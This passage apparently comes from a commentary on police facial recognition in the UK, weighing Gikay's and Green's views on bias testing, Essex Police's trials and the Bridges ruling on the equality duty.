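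Gikay is right that some problems appear only in use. The police inspectorate found that investigators submit blurred pictures and mistake a lead for evidence, which a laboratory test with clear portraits would not have revealed. Essex Police is perhaps his best example. The force used its cameras, commissioned tests, paused when one found a disparity and resumed after another test. But supervised use produces evidence about reviewers only if somebody collects it. Police have searched faces in the national database for more than a decade without publishing an error rate for the people who check the results.

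The law is closer to Green's position on when a force must consider bias. The Court of Appeal held that a public body must meet the equality duty before and while it considers a policy, so a force cannot start using a system and leave the question of bias until later. But the law has been closer to Gikay's position on what happens when a force breaches that duty. The court granted Bridges a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order it to stop using the cameras.
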